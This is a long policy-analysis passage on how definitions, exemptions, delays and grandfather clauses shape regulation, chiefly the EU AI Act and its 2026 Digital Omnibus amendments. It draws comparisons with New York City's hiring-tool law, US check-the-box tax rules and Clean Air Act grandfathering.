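If a bank retrains another company's general-purpose model on its own documents and offers the result to other banks, the bank might be the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, or just a customer of the original developer. The AI Act does not specify how much a model has to change to count as new.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25, so a company that retrains it with 1.1 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider but one that uses 9 × 10^24 does not. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If the company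 cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

At the earlier examples' price of $140 million per 10^26 operations, the first company could spend $12.6 million on computing without taking on a provider's duties for the model. It would have those duties if it spent the same amount training its own model from scratch. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The $12.6 million would pay for 9 × 10^24 operations, 90 times that threshold.

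A relative test also lets companies use more computation to modify a large model than a small one before any duties begin. A modification that takes 2 × 10^24 operations makes a company a provider if the original model took 3 × 10^24, but not if it took 3 × 10^25. Computation is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters, since someone can remove much of a model's safety training with far less than 1% of the original computation. If three unrelated companies each add 30% of the original computation in turn, the final model has had 1.9 times the original training, yet on a plain reading none of the three is a provider.

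The original developer cannot use the test this way, because anything it does to the model after the main training run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. It therefore can't call some of its training a "modification" and leave that part out of the total.

The Commission set the threshold high on purpose. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A great many businesses therefore benefit from the guideline, but hardly any need the threshold to be this high. Ordinary fine-tuning uses so little computation that nearly all of them would still be exempt at the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested. Only the few companies that plan to add between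 15% and 33% have a real stake. The guidelines are the Commission's own non-binding interpretation, which it can revise without a vote in Parliament.

### A provider's own judgment of risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts CVs, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives it as an example. But under Article 6(3), the provider of a system on the list can conclude that it isn't high-risk after all. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sets out the four conditions, of which the system has to meet one:

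1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already done.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A program that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table probably meets the first condition. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of turning unstructured information into structured data. A program that ranks the candidates does not meet the condition. Programs that summarise each CV for a recruiter fall in between. A provider could call them preparatory, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries is judging candidates on the information the program selected.

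Article 6(3) is less useful for hiring software than it looks, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. A provider whose software scores job candidates would therefore struggle to argue that it does not profile them.

A provider that uses the exemption has to write down its assessment before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. It also has to enter the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration. Parliament and the member states kept it, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

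However, the amendments shortened the database entry. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows that providers must still give their contact details, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and the condition they rely on. They no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or give a "short summary of the grounds" for their conclusion, both of which were required by the original list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. A journalist or a rival can therefore see that a provider considers its recruitment software preparatory, but not why. Only the authorities can demand the reasons, and the database now gives them less information for deciding which providers to ask.

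The authorities can also reclassify a system if they disagree with the provider's self-assessment, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its system as a general-purpose product, useful for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

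The draft guidelines require a narrow reading of the four conditions, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Cuatrecasas adds that a provider cannot claim the exemption for one component of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A CV summariser that feeds a ranking program would therefore not qualify. But the guidelines will not bind the courts, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported in the spring that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The duties for listed uses do not begin until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will claim the exemption.

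The 2026 amendments gave providers more influence over whether their AI counts as a safety component. AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products is high-risk. Under the amending regulation, a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance have no such function. A company that makes software for gas boilers therefore has more reason to describe it as a way to save fuel rather than as a safety feature.

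### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has enforced a rule of this kind, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

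The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the department's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

Suppose an employer gives each candidate a total score, with 40% for the tool's rating, 30% for an interview and 30% for experience. The tool carries the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the tool, 33% for the interview and 34% for experience, the law no longer applies, although the tool may well produce almost the same list of hires. An employer that never writes its weights down can even more easily decide that the tool was only one consideration among many.

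In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers to test what a job applicant could find out. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The students found no audit for 373 employers, but this does not show that those employers were avoiding the law. Some may not use automated tools at all. Others may use one that carries too little weight to be covered, or may have published an audit that the students did not find. The rest are breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone or explain why. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where a missing audit is evidence of neither a violation nor lawful avoidance.

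The audits that employers did publish may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in discrimination cases. An employer with a poor result has more reason than others to decide that the definition did not require it to have an audit, although the tools in the published audits may simply have been fair by this measure.

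In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had received two complaints in two years and that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city reached the right place.

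DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The gap between 1 and 17 is due more to the department than to the definition, since both teams applied the same law to the same companies. But the definition probably contributed to the shortage of complaints. A candidate usually learns about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't send one, which is a problem that better handling of phone complaints would not solve.

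The department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. It could also revise the three-part test without a city council vote, because the test is in the department's own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) and required employers to give notice that they use AI. An employer gains much less from reweighting its criteria if the law bans the discrimination itself.

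### The tax box that companies could tick

American tax law once distinguished corporations from partnerships with a test so easy to manipulate that the Treasury abandoned it and let businesses choose their classification. A corporation pays tax on its own profits, and a partnership does not. Until the end of 1996, the IRS classified most unincorporated businesses by looking for four typical features of a corporation, such as limited liability and freely transferable shares. A business with at least three of them was taxed as a corporation.

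Lawyers learned to draft around the test. A client that wanted to be taxed as a partnership could have limited liability and central management, provided its agreement restricted transfers and ended the business on certain events. Businesses that could afford this advice could already choose their tax status. The "check-the-box" rules, in force since January 1997, extended that choice to most unincorporated businesses, which could now make it on a short form. A business with a single owner could ask the IRS to treat it as part of that owner.

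The Treasury mainly wanted to make things simpler for domestic firms, but it also applied the rules to foreign companies, except for a list of types that always counted as corporations. Multinationals quickly used this to lower their taxes. Suppose an American group owns a company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a factory company in Europe. The Cayman company lends the factory company $200 million at 5%. The factory company deducts the $10 million of yearly interest from its profits and, at a local tax rate of 40%, saves $4 million a year in tax. The Cayman Islands do not tax the interest.

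Since 1962 the United States had discouraged such arrangements by immediately taxing American parents on certain income of their foreign subsidiaries, including most interest from related companies. At the 35% rate then in force, the parent would owe $3.5 million, and the arrangement would gain the group only $500,000. But if the group ticked the box on the form that made the factory company part of the Cayman company, American law would treat the two as one company, which cannot lend money to itself. The interest would then not count as income in the United States but would remain deductible in Europe, saving the group $3.5 million a year.

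The Treasury had said in 1996 that it would watch for abuse abroad. In January 1998 the IRS issued Notice 98-11, which announced regulations against such arrangements, and temporary regulations followed in March. Multinational companies and their advisers lobbied hard against them. They argued that the tax they saved was mostly foreign, and that the American government had no reason to protect other countries' revenue at American companies' expense. The Treasury held that the 1962 law existed to stop companies from moving profits to tax havens, whichever country lost the revenue. Members of Congress from both parties objected that a change this large was for Congress to make. The Treasury withdrew the notice in June. New proposals in 1999 would have taken effect only five years after becoming final, and they never took effect.

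In 2006 Congress gave the companies a related benefit in the statute itself. The "look-through" rule exempted many payments of interest, royalties and dividends between foreign subsidiaries from immediate American tax, even when no company had ticked a box. The rule was meant to last three years, but Congress renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025.

By then the companies had defeated a second attempt to limit the choice. President Obama's 2009 budget plan proposed restricting the use of check-the-box for foreign companies. The Treasury expected this to raise $86.5 billion over ten years, but the administration dropped the proposal the following year. In 2013 a Senate subcommittee reported that Apple had used check-the-box and other provisions to avoid American tax on $44 billion of foreign income in four years. In 2017 Congress made the choice less valuable by introducing a minimum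 tax on foreign profits, but it did not abolish the choice.

The IRS could act without Congress here, as it later did against Son of BOSS, but it still lost. The multinationals were using a choice that the Treasury had given them a year earlier, and their allies in Congress could overrule the IRS. The Commission's power over Article 6(3) has a similar weakness. The Commission can change the article's four conditions by delegated act, which alters limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative vote, but either Parliament or the member states can block the change within three months.

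### Who gains from an unclear definition?

The multinationals that fought Notice 98-11 were large, few and already organised, and each had millions of dollars a year at stake. Employers that use hiring tools are in a different position. Suppose 4,000 of them each save $15,000 a year by treating the same vendor's tool as exempt. Together they save $60 million, but none would spend much to protect its share. By Olson's reasoning, most would leave defending the exemption to others.

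The vendor has a better reason to organise, because if a city widened the definition, all of the vendor's customers would face a new cost at once and some might stop using the tool. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only if AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Workday could argue that software which only collects signals for a recruiter does not meet this narrow test. The company may also sincerely think that lawmakers should focus on the decisions where AI matters most.

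Employers can also act through organisations that already exist for other purposes. When the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) invited comments on its draft rules, one respondent asked it to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition of a covered tool. The hospital group NYU Langone Health also sent comments. Writing to an agency takes little effort, so even employers that stand to save little may do it. Officials may hear from few job applicants, because applicants who do not know that a tool rejected them are very poorly organised.

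Lawyers, auditors and consultants gain from unclear definitions because they can charge for an opinion on whether a client is covered. They would lose that work if the definition became obvious or the law disappeared. DLA Piper describes coverage under the New York law as highly fact-specific and recommends that employers consult counsel. That description is probably accurate, and the recommendation also brings law firms business. This doesn't make law firms defenders of the gap, because much of their published advice warns clients to expect stricter enforcement and to comply early. A firm that sells bias audits would do better under a broad definition than under a vague one.

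Companies that benefit from an unclear definition also cannot be sure that it exempts them. An employer that thinks it is probably exempt will hesitate to build its recruitment around the exemption, because it may turn out to be wrong, and a buyer will pay little for a saving that a regulator could end with one letter. A vague gap is therefore worth less than a clear one of the same size, and its users have less to defend. If a regulator settles the doubt in their favour, they can start to rely on the saving. The Treasury did this for multinationals in 1997, and within a year they had enough at stake to stop it from reversing the decision.

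## Exemptions, delays and protection for existing systems

An exemption written into the law gives a company more certainty than a vague definition does. Its beneficiaries have often asked for it, so it can have defenders from the day the law passes. The EU AI Act exempts several kinds of developer and use, postpones some duties for everyone, and protects many systems already on sale when the duties begin.

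### Open-source models

A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation or prepare information for businesses that build on the model. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the licence must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights (the trained parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Finished open-source AI systems have a separate exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. That exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

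The Act's stated reason for the exemption is that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other groups asked for lighter duties in a joint 2023 paper. The exemption benefits Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, which publish many of their models, and the businesses that build on those models. Meta's Llama models probably do not qualify, because their licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out such restrictions for exempt models.

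For most small models the exemption serves the law's purpose, since anyone can examine a published model directly. But nobody can tell from the weights how the developer tested the model, and the developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest open models when it appeared in January 2025, was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the exemption applies until it does.

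### Smaller firms

The Act caps fines for most breaches of the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (those with fewer than 250 staff). In July 2026 the EU's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million.

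A mid-cap with €100 million in turnover would have risked a fine of up to €15 million under the old text and now risks at most €3 million. If compliance costs €400,000, as in the earlier example, such a company saves money on average by wrongly classifying its system as not high-risk when its chance of being fined is below 13%, up from 2.7% under the old cap. Mid-caps may also file simplified technical documentation, which product certification bodies must accept.

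The reason given in the amending regulation is that growing companies suddenly face the rules for large ones. The change does make that jump smaller. The maximum fine for a company that outgrew the old category at €50 million in turnover would have risen from €1.5 million to €15 million, while the maximum for one that outgrows the new category at €150 million rises from €4.5 million to €15 million. The relief seems to have come more from a general programme to simplify EU laws than from AI lobbying. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten packages of simplified EU laws since February 2025, including one on small mid-caps.

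A firm's size is a poor guide to the harm its software can do, because a company with 300 employees can sell a program that ranks a million job applicants. The amendments address this by requiring smaller providers to keep the same "degree of rigour" and level of protection. The amendments therefore weaken deterrence and reduce paperwork without lowering the standard itself.

### Research and national security

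The Act excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The stated aims are to support innovation and respect freedom of science. National governments added the exclusion for scientific research to their common position in December 2022.

The research exemption may be too narrow to help universities, its obvious beneficiaries, as much as they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's obligations apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise, and that the exceptions often do not fit how they work. For example, a university group that releases a tool for others to use can no longer rely on the exclusion for work before release.

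The national security exclusion is much broader. It covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. The official justification in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* rests partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled the text in the final stage of the talks.

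Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their suppliers benefit from this exclusion, which national governments wanted. The regulation covers police use of AI to catch burglars but not an intelligence service's use of the same software. A counterterrorism operation could be covered or exempt, and Verfassungsblog warns that the difficulty of separating national from public security will create legal uncertainty.

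People who think the Act should protect against all state surveillance will say this exemption defeats its purpose, but deleting the clause would not fully solve the problem because the limit comes from the treaties. The exemption is also about as hard to remove as an exemption can be, because the governments that benefit from it would have to approve any amendment.

### Models that never leave the developer

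*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Unlike California's SB 53, the EU AI Act does not specify whether it covers such internal use. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question.

The argument that the Act covers internal use is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the equivalent clause mentions only placing them on the market. The Act's preamble adds that a model does not count as placed on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses a secret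 model to help train its next commercial one could argue at length that this use is not "essential" to the commercial product.

A developer might also claim the research exclusion. Pistillo reads it narrowly, as covering only AI that the developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. On that reading, the Act covers a model that helps with experiments but also screens job applicants. If a developer later releases a model, the developer's duties extend back over the model's whole life, including development before release. The gap is therefore widest for models that a company never releases.

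Nobody appears to have asked for this exemption. The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, which regulates goods when they reach the market, and its drafters probably gave little thought to products that their makers never release. The largest laboratories gain from the exemption, especially American ones, because a model used only by staff in San Francisco may not be in use "in the Union".

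This gap defeats the law's purpose more clearly than the exemptions for open models or small firms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and developers use that ability mainly internally. A developer that came to rely on unreleased models for most of its research would also have a strong interest in keeping regulators away from them.

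### The campaign of late 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal included no duties for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. That November, when the negotiations were nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for "foundation models". In a joint paper, they proposed that developers publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

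Two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had much to gain. Mistral was seven months old, and one of its founding advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. He warned that the Act could kill the company. Aleph Alpha made similar arguments in Germany. The public case was that Europe had few developers of its own, that they could afford fewer lawyers than their American rivals, and that harm comes from how people use a model.

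Opponents replied that if the law regulated only uses, the businesses that build on a model would be responsible for faults that only its developer could fix. An association of small European technology companies agreed with them, so small firms on both sides were seeking legislators' sympathy.

The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models, but it reserved the heavier ones mainly for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and partially exempted open-source developers. France and Germany got much of what they wanted on scope, though they had failed to prevent binding duties.

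The benefit to Mistral did not last long. In February 2024 Mistral released its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that the company was Europe's independent alternative. By July, outside estimates put its newest model at about twice the threshold. In 2025 Mistral signed the Act's code of practice.

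The campaign fits Olson's theory poorly, because the young company had little money and no established trade association. The campaign's strength came from governments that wanted a national champion. Callander's account fits better, because in it a popular message is a source of power separate from money.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

A delay exempts everyone until a set date. The Act's duties for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because the technical standards were late. A standard turns a general requirement, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into tests that an engineer can run, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Under the proposal, the duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support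 were ready, and no later than December 2027.

The negotiations broke down at the end of April 2026 over AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Koever, 2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). In June the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments gave their final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

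| High-risk AI | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028, through a separate machinery law |

The legislators dropped the link to the standards and fixed the dates to provide legal certainty. The delay will therefore end without another vote, as it would under a sunset clause. But if the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for a second postponement.

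In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, reports that large technology companies also lobbied for more time, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said too much regulation was holding back industrial AI.

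Banks, employers, manufacturers and the companies that sell them software gain most from the Omnibus's new dates. Critics told Reuters that Europe was caving in to Big Tech, which is only partly right, because the Omnibus did not postpone the general-purpose model duties. Those duties fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google and had applied since August 2025. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person's knowledge. EU data-protection law already gives some protection against this, but it does not require the lender's software supplier to test for bias before selling the product.

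There was a real reason for the delay. According to the amending regulation, standards and national authorities were both behind schedule, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. A company would have had to guess what the law required and might have had to redo the work a year later. But companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so some of those who gain from a delay also influence how long the work takes. There is no sign that they slowed it down on purpose.

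For one company, the delay is not worth much. Postponing a single cost K by t years, at a discount rate r, saves

K × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^t)

With K at €400,000, r at 10% and a delay of 16 months, the saving is about €48,000, plus the cost of maintaining compliance during those months. The political effect may be larger, because Coate and Morris's model implies that companies become less hostile to a rule once they have paid to comply with it. The delay came before most companies had paid, and those that had prepared early learned that waiting would have been cheaper.

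The duties would have started automatically, so the companies that wanted a delay needed a new law, whereas defenders of carried interest only have to block bills. The companies got their law in eight months. A start date in a statute is evidently a weak commitment when the government is not ready to enforce it and industry has a good argument for delay.

The same law also closed a gap unusually fast. Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok created millions of sexualised deepfakes within days, Koever reports. Parliament backed a ban on tools for making them in March, and it has applied since 2 December. The harm was easy to see, the victims had public sympathy and hardly anyone would defend the tools openly. The Commission had also wanted to give existing generative systems six months from August 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, but negotiators cut this to four in the final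 law.

The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the deal as making the Act easier for businesses while keeping its benefits for society. Some critics of the Act wanted larger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only postponed the problem. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes similar complaints from business about the EU's whole simplification drive. If Raposo is right, the same companies will ask for further changes before December 2027.

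### The machinery carve-out

The AI Act divides regulated products into two lists. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products on the first list, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, alongside each product's own safety law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products on the second list, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into each product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first list to the second.

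The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the AI Act's own duties start to apply to toys and lifts. If the Commission acts on time and copies the requirements faithfully, machinery makers gain no extra time and have one law to follow instead of two. If the Commission is late, no equivalent duties apply to machinery until it finishes. Before the change, the duties would have started automatically.

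Experience with the second list is not encouraging. Two years after the AI Act became law, the amending regulation still provided only that those product laws would incorporate the requirements "in due course", although there is a deadline for machinery.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to recognise a colleague, and nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act would have required safeguards against this, that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent, and that the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. They also fear that the Commission will copy the Act's requirements in a weaker form.

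The main argument for the change is that the two laws overlapped, so a manufacturer of an AI-controlled press would have had to manage risks, write documentation and prove conformity under both. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the essential health and safety requirements for machinery remain fully in force. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and requires machines with such components to keep records of safety decisions for a year. This addresses part of the problem in the forklift example, although a narrow reading of "self-evolving" would exclude a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

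The amending regulation supports both sides. One passage says that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", while another says that applying it together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". Both can be true, because two laws can address different risks and still require similar paperwork. But legislators could have solved that kind of overlap by accepting one set of documents for both laws, which the Act already partly allowed.

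Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to "sustained lobbying by sections of the machinery industry" without naming companies. VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, has complained of double regulation, and the head of Siemens, Roland Busch, called in July 2025 for the EU to revise its AI rules. The industry also had a powerful ally in Merz, who criticised the burden on industrial AI. It is harder to show which of them won this concession. In June 2026, a month after the May deal, the Commission chose Siemens' chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, to advise it on industrial uses of AI. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported objections to the choice, which came too late to explain the deal.

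Other industries may now ask for similar treatment, and the Omnibus gives them a way to get some of it without a new law. If the law covering a product offers equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the AI Act's duties for that product by delegated act. Koever reports that the consumer organisation BEUC calls this a back door for further deregulation. The final text requires that the overall level of protection not fall, and Parliament or the member states can block each act. Makers of medical devices and lifts still have a reason to argue that the laws covering their products offer equivalent protection.

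### Systems already on the market

The AI Act also contains grandfather clauses, which leave existing systems under the old, lighter rules. Most of these clauses expire. The table combines dates from the original Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), with those from the Omnibus.

| Existing system | Released before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
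| Generative systems that must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large border and justice databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |

Private companies' high-risk systems are therefore the only ones in the table that can stay exempt indefinitely. The Omnibus made this protection more valuable. It delayed the start date and with it the cutoff, so hiring software released in the 16 months after August 2026 can now qualify. It also specified that the protection applies to a "type and model" of system, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements.

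This makes sense for a factory that produces the same lift controller for years, but it is generous to software companies, which can copy a program at almost no cost. Suppose two companies develop similar programs for ranking job applicants. One sells its program to a single employer in November 2027, and the other launches in January 2028. The first can then sell the same program to 5,000 employers without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight, while the second must meet them. A company that plans to launch in early 2028 therefore has a reason to hurry, even if its program needs more testing.

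The first company would also gain from keeping the law strict for newcomers, because it would lose its advantage over them if legislators repealed the duties altogether. If legislators ended its exemption instead, it would have to pay for compliance. Small French firms below the 50-employee threshold were in the same position.

There are good reasons to protect existing systems. Companies designed them under the old law, and changing a finished product often costs more than building a new one to the new standard. A hospital or bank may depend on software that its supplier would withdraw rather than recertify. These reasons support a grace period, like the one the Act gives public authorities, better than they support a permanent exemption.

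### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

American air pollution law shows what can happen when such protection has no end date. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new power plants and factories, and amendments in 1977 added a demanding permit review. Existing plants were generally exempt from both unless their owners made changes that increased emissions. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close.

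Because the pollution rule applied only to new plants, it gave owners a reason to keep old ones open. Suppose an old coal plant produces electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour, a cost that rises by $1 each year, and a new plant would produce it for $45. With no pollution rule, the owner replaces the old plant after 5 years. If new plants must have equipment that adds $10 per megawatt-hour, the owner waits 15 years. If the rule covers old plants too, and cleaning this one up adds $12 per megawatt-hour, the owner replaces it after 3 years.

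In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the Harvard economist Robert Stavins argued that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment, raise the cost of reducing pollution, and can make pollution worse for a time. He wrote that legislators like them because controls are often cheaper to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, and because it seems unfair to change the rules for an investment already made. Existing firms can also lobby, while many of the firms that would build new plants do not exist yet.

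The evidence for an effect on investment is stronger than the evidence for an effect on pollution. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that stricter regulation of new plants had raised the average age of American utilities' equipment, but did not find that this had clearly increased emissions. List and colleagues (2004) studied factories in New York State and found that the permit review discouraged owners from modifying existing plants but did little to make dirty ones close. According to the Government Accountability Office, generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from American fossil-fuel units in 2010 and 75% of the sulphur dioxide.

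Owners fought for decades over what counted as a modification. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to let them replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's value without a review, but a federal court struck down the rule in 2006. The government had also sued several utilities for rebuilding old plants without permits. One of them, American Electric Power, agreed in 2007 to install pollution controls worth about $4.6 billion.

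By then, Congress had closed much of the gap for one pollutant, sulphur dioxide. In 1990 it capped total emissions of the gas from power plants and let their owners trade permits. The first phase, which began in 1995, applied mainly to large old coal plants. Owners received most of the permits free, which gave them something valuable in return for the protection they lost.

### How long does an AI system last?

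A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and successors in August and November of the same year. A grandfather clause is worth much less to the owner of something that soon becomes obsolete. With the formula for a delayed cost, a company that would otherwise spend €400,000 on compliance saves the following amounts if it has to comply when it next redesigns its product:

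| Time until the redesign | Saving at 10% a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | €19,000 |
| 2 years | €69,000 |
| 10 years | €246,000 |
| 40 years | €391,000 |

Developers of general-purpose models do not seem to have rushed to qualify for the two extra years to comply that models released before 2 August 2025 received. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff. It could presumably have launched a week earlier if the extra time had been worth much to it.

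Systems classed as high-risk under the Act can last far longer than the models inside them. Banks and hospitals keep software for many years, partly because replacing it means retraining staff and changing other systems that depend on it. A supplier with an exempt program may also put off improvements that would count as a significant change, as factory owners did under the permit review. Job applicants would then be assessed by an older and perhaps less accurate program because of a law meant to protect them.

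Fast progress in AI could also end the protection without any new law. Many suppliers build their products on another company's model and must switch when that company withdraws it. If regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change in design, most exempt systems built this way will lose their exemption within a few years. If regulators treat it as routine maintenance, a supplier could replace almost everything that matters in its product and stay exempt, which is roughly what American utilities wanted from the 20% rule.

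## Chip export limits and the sales they allowed

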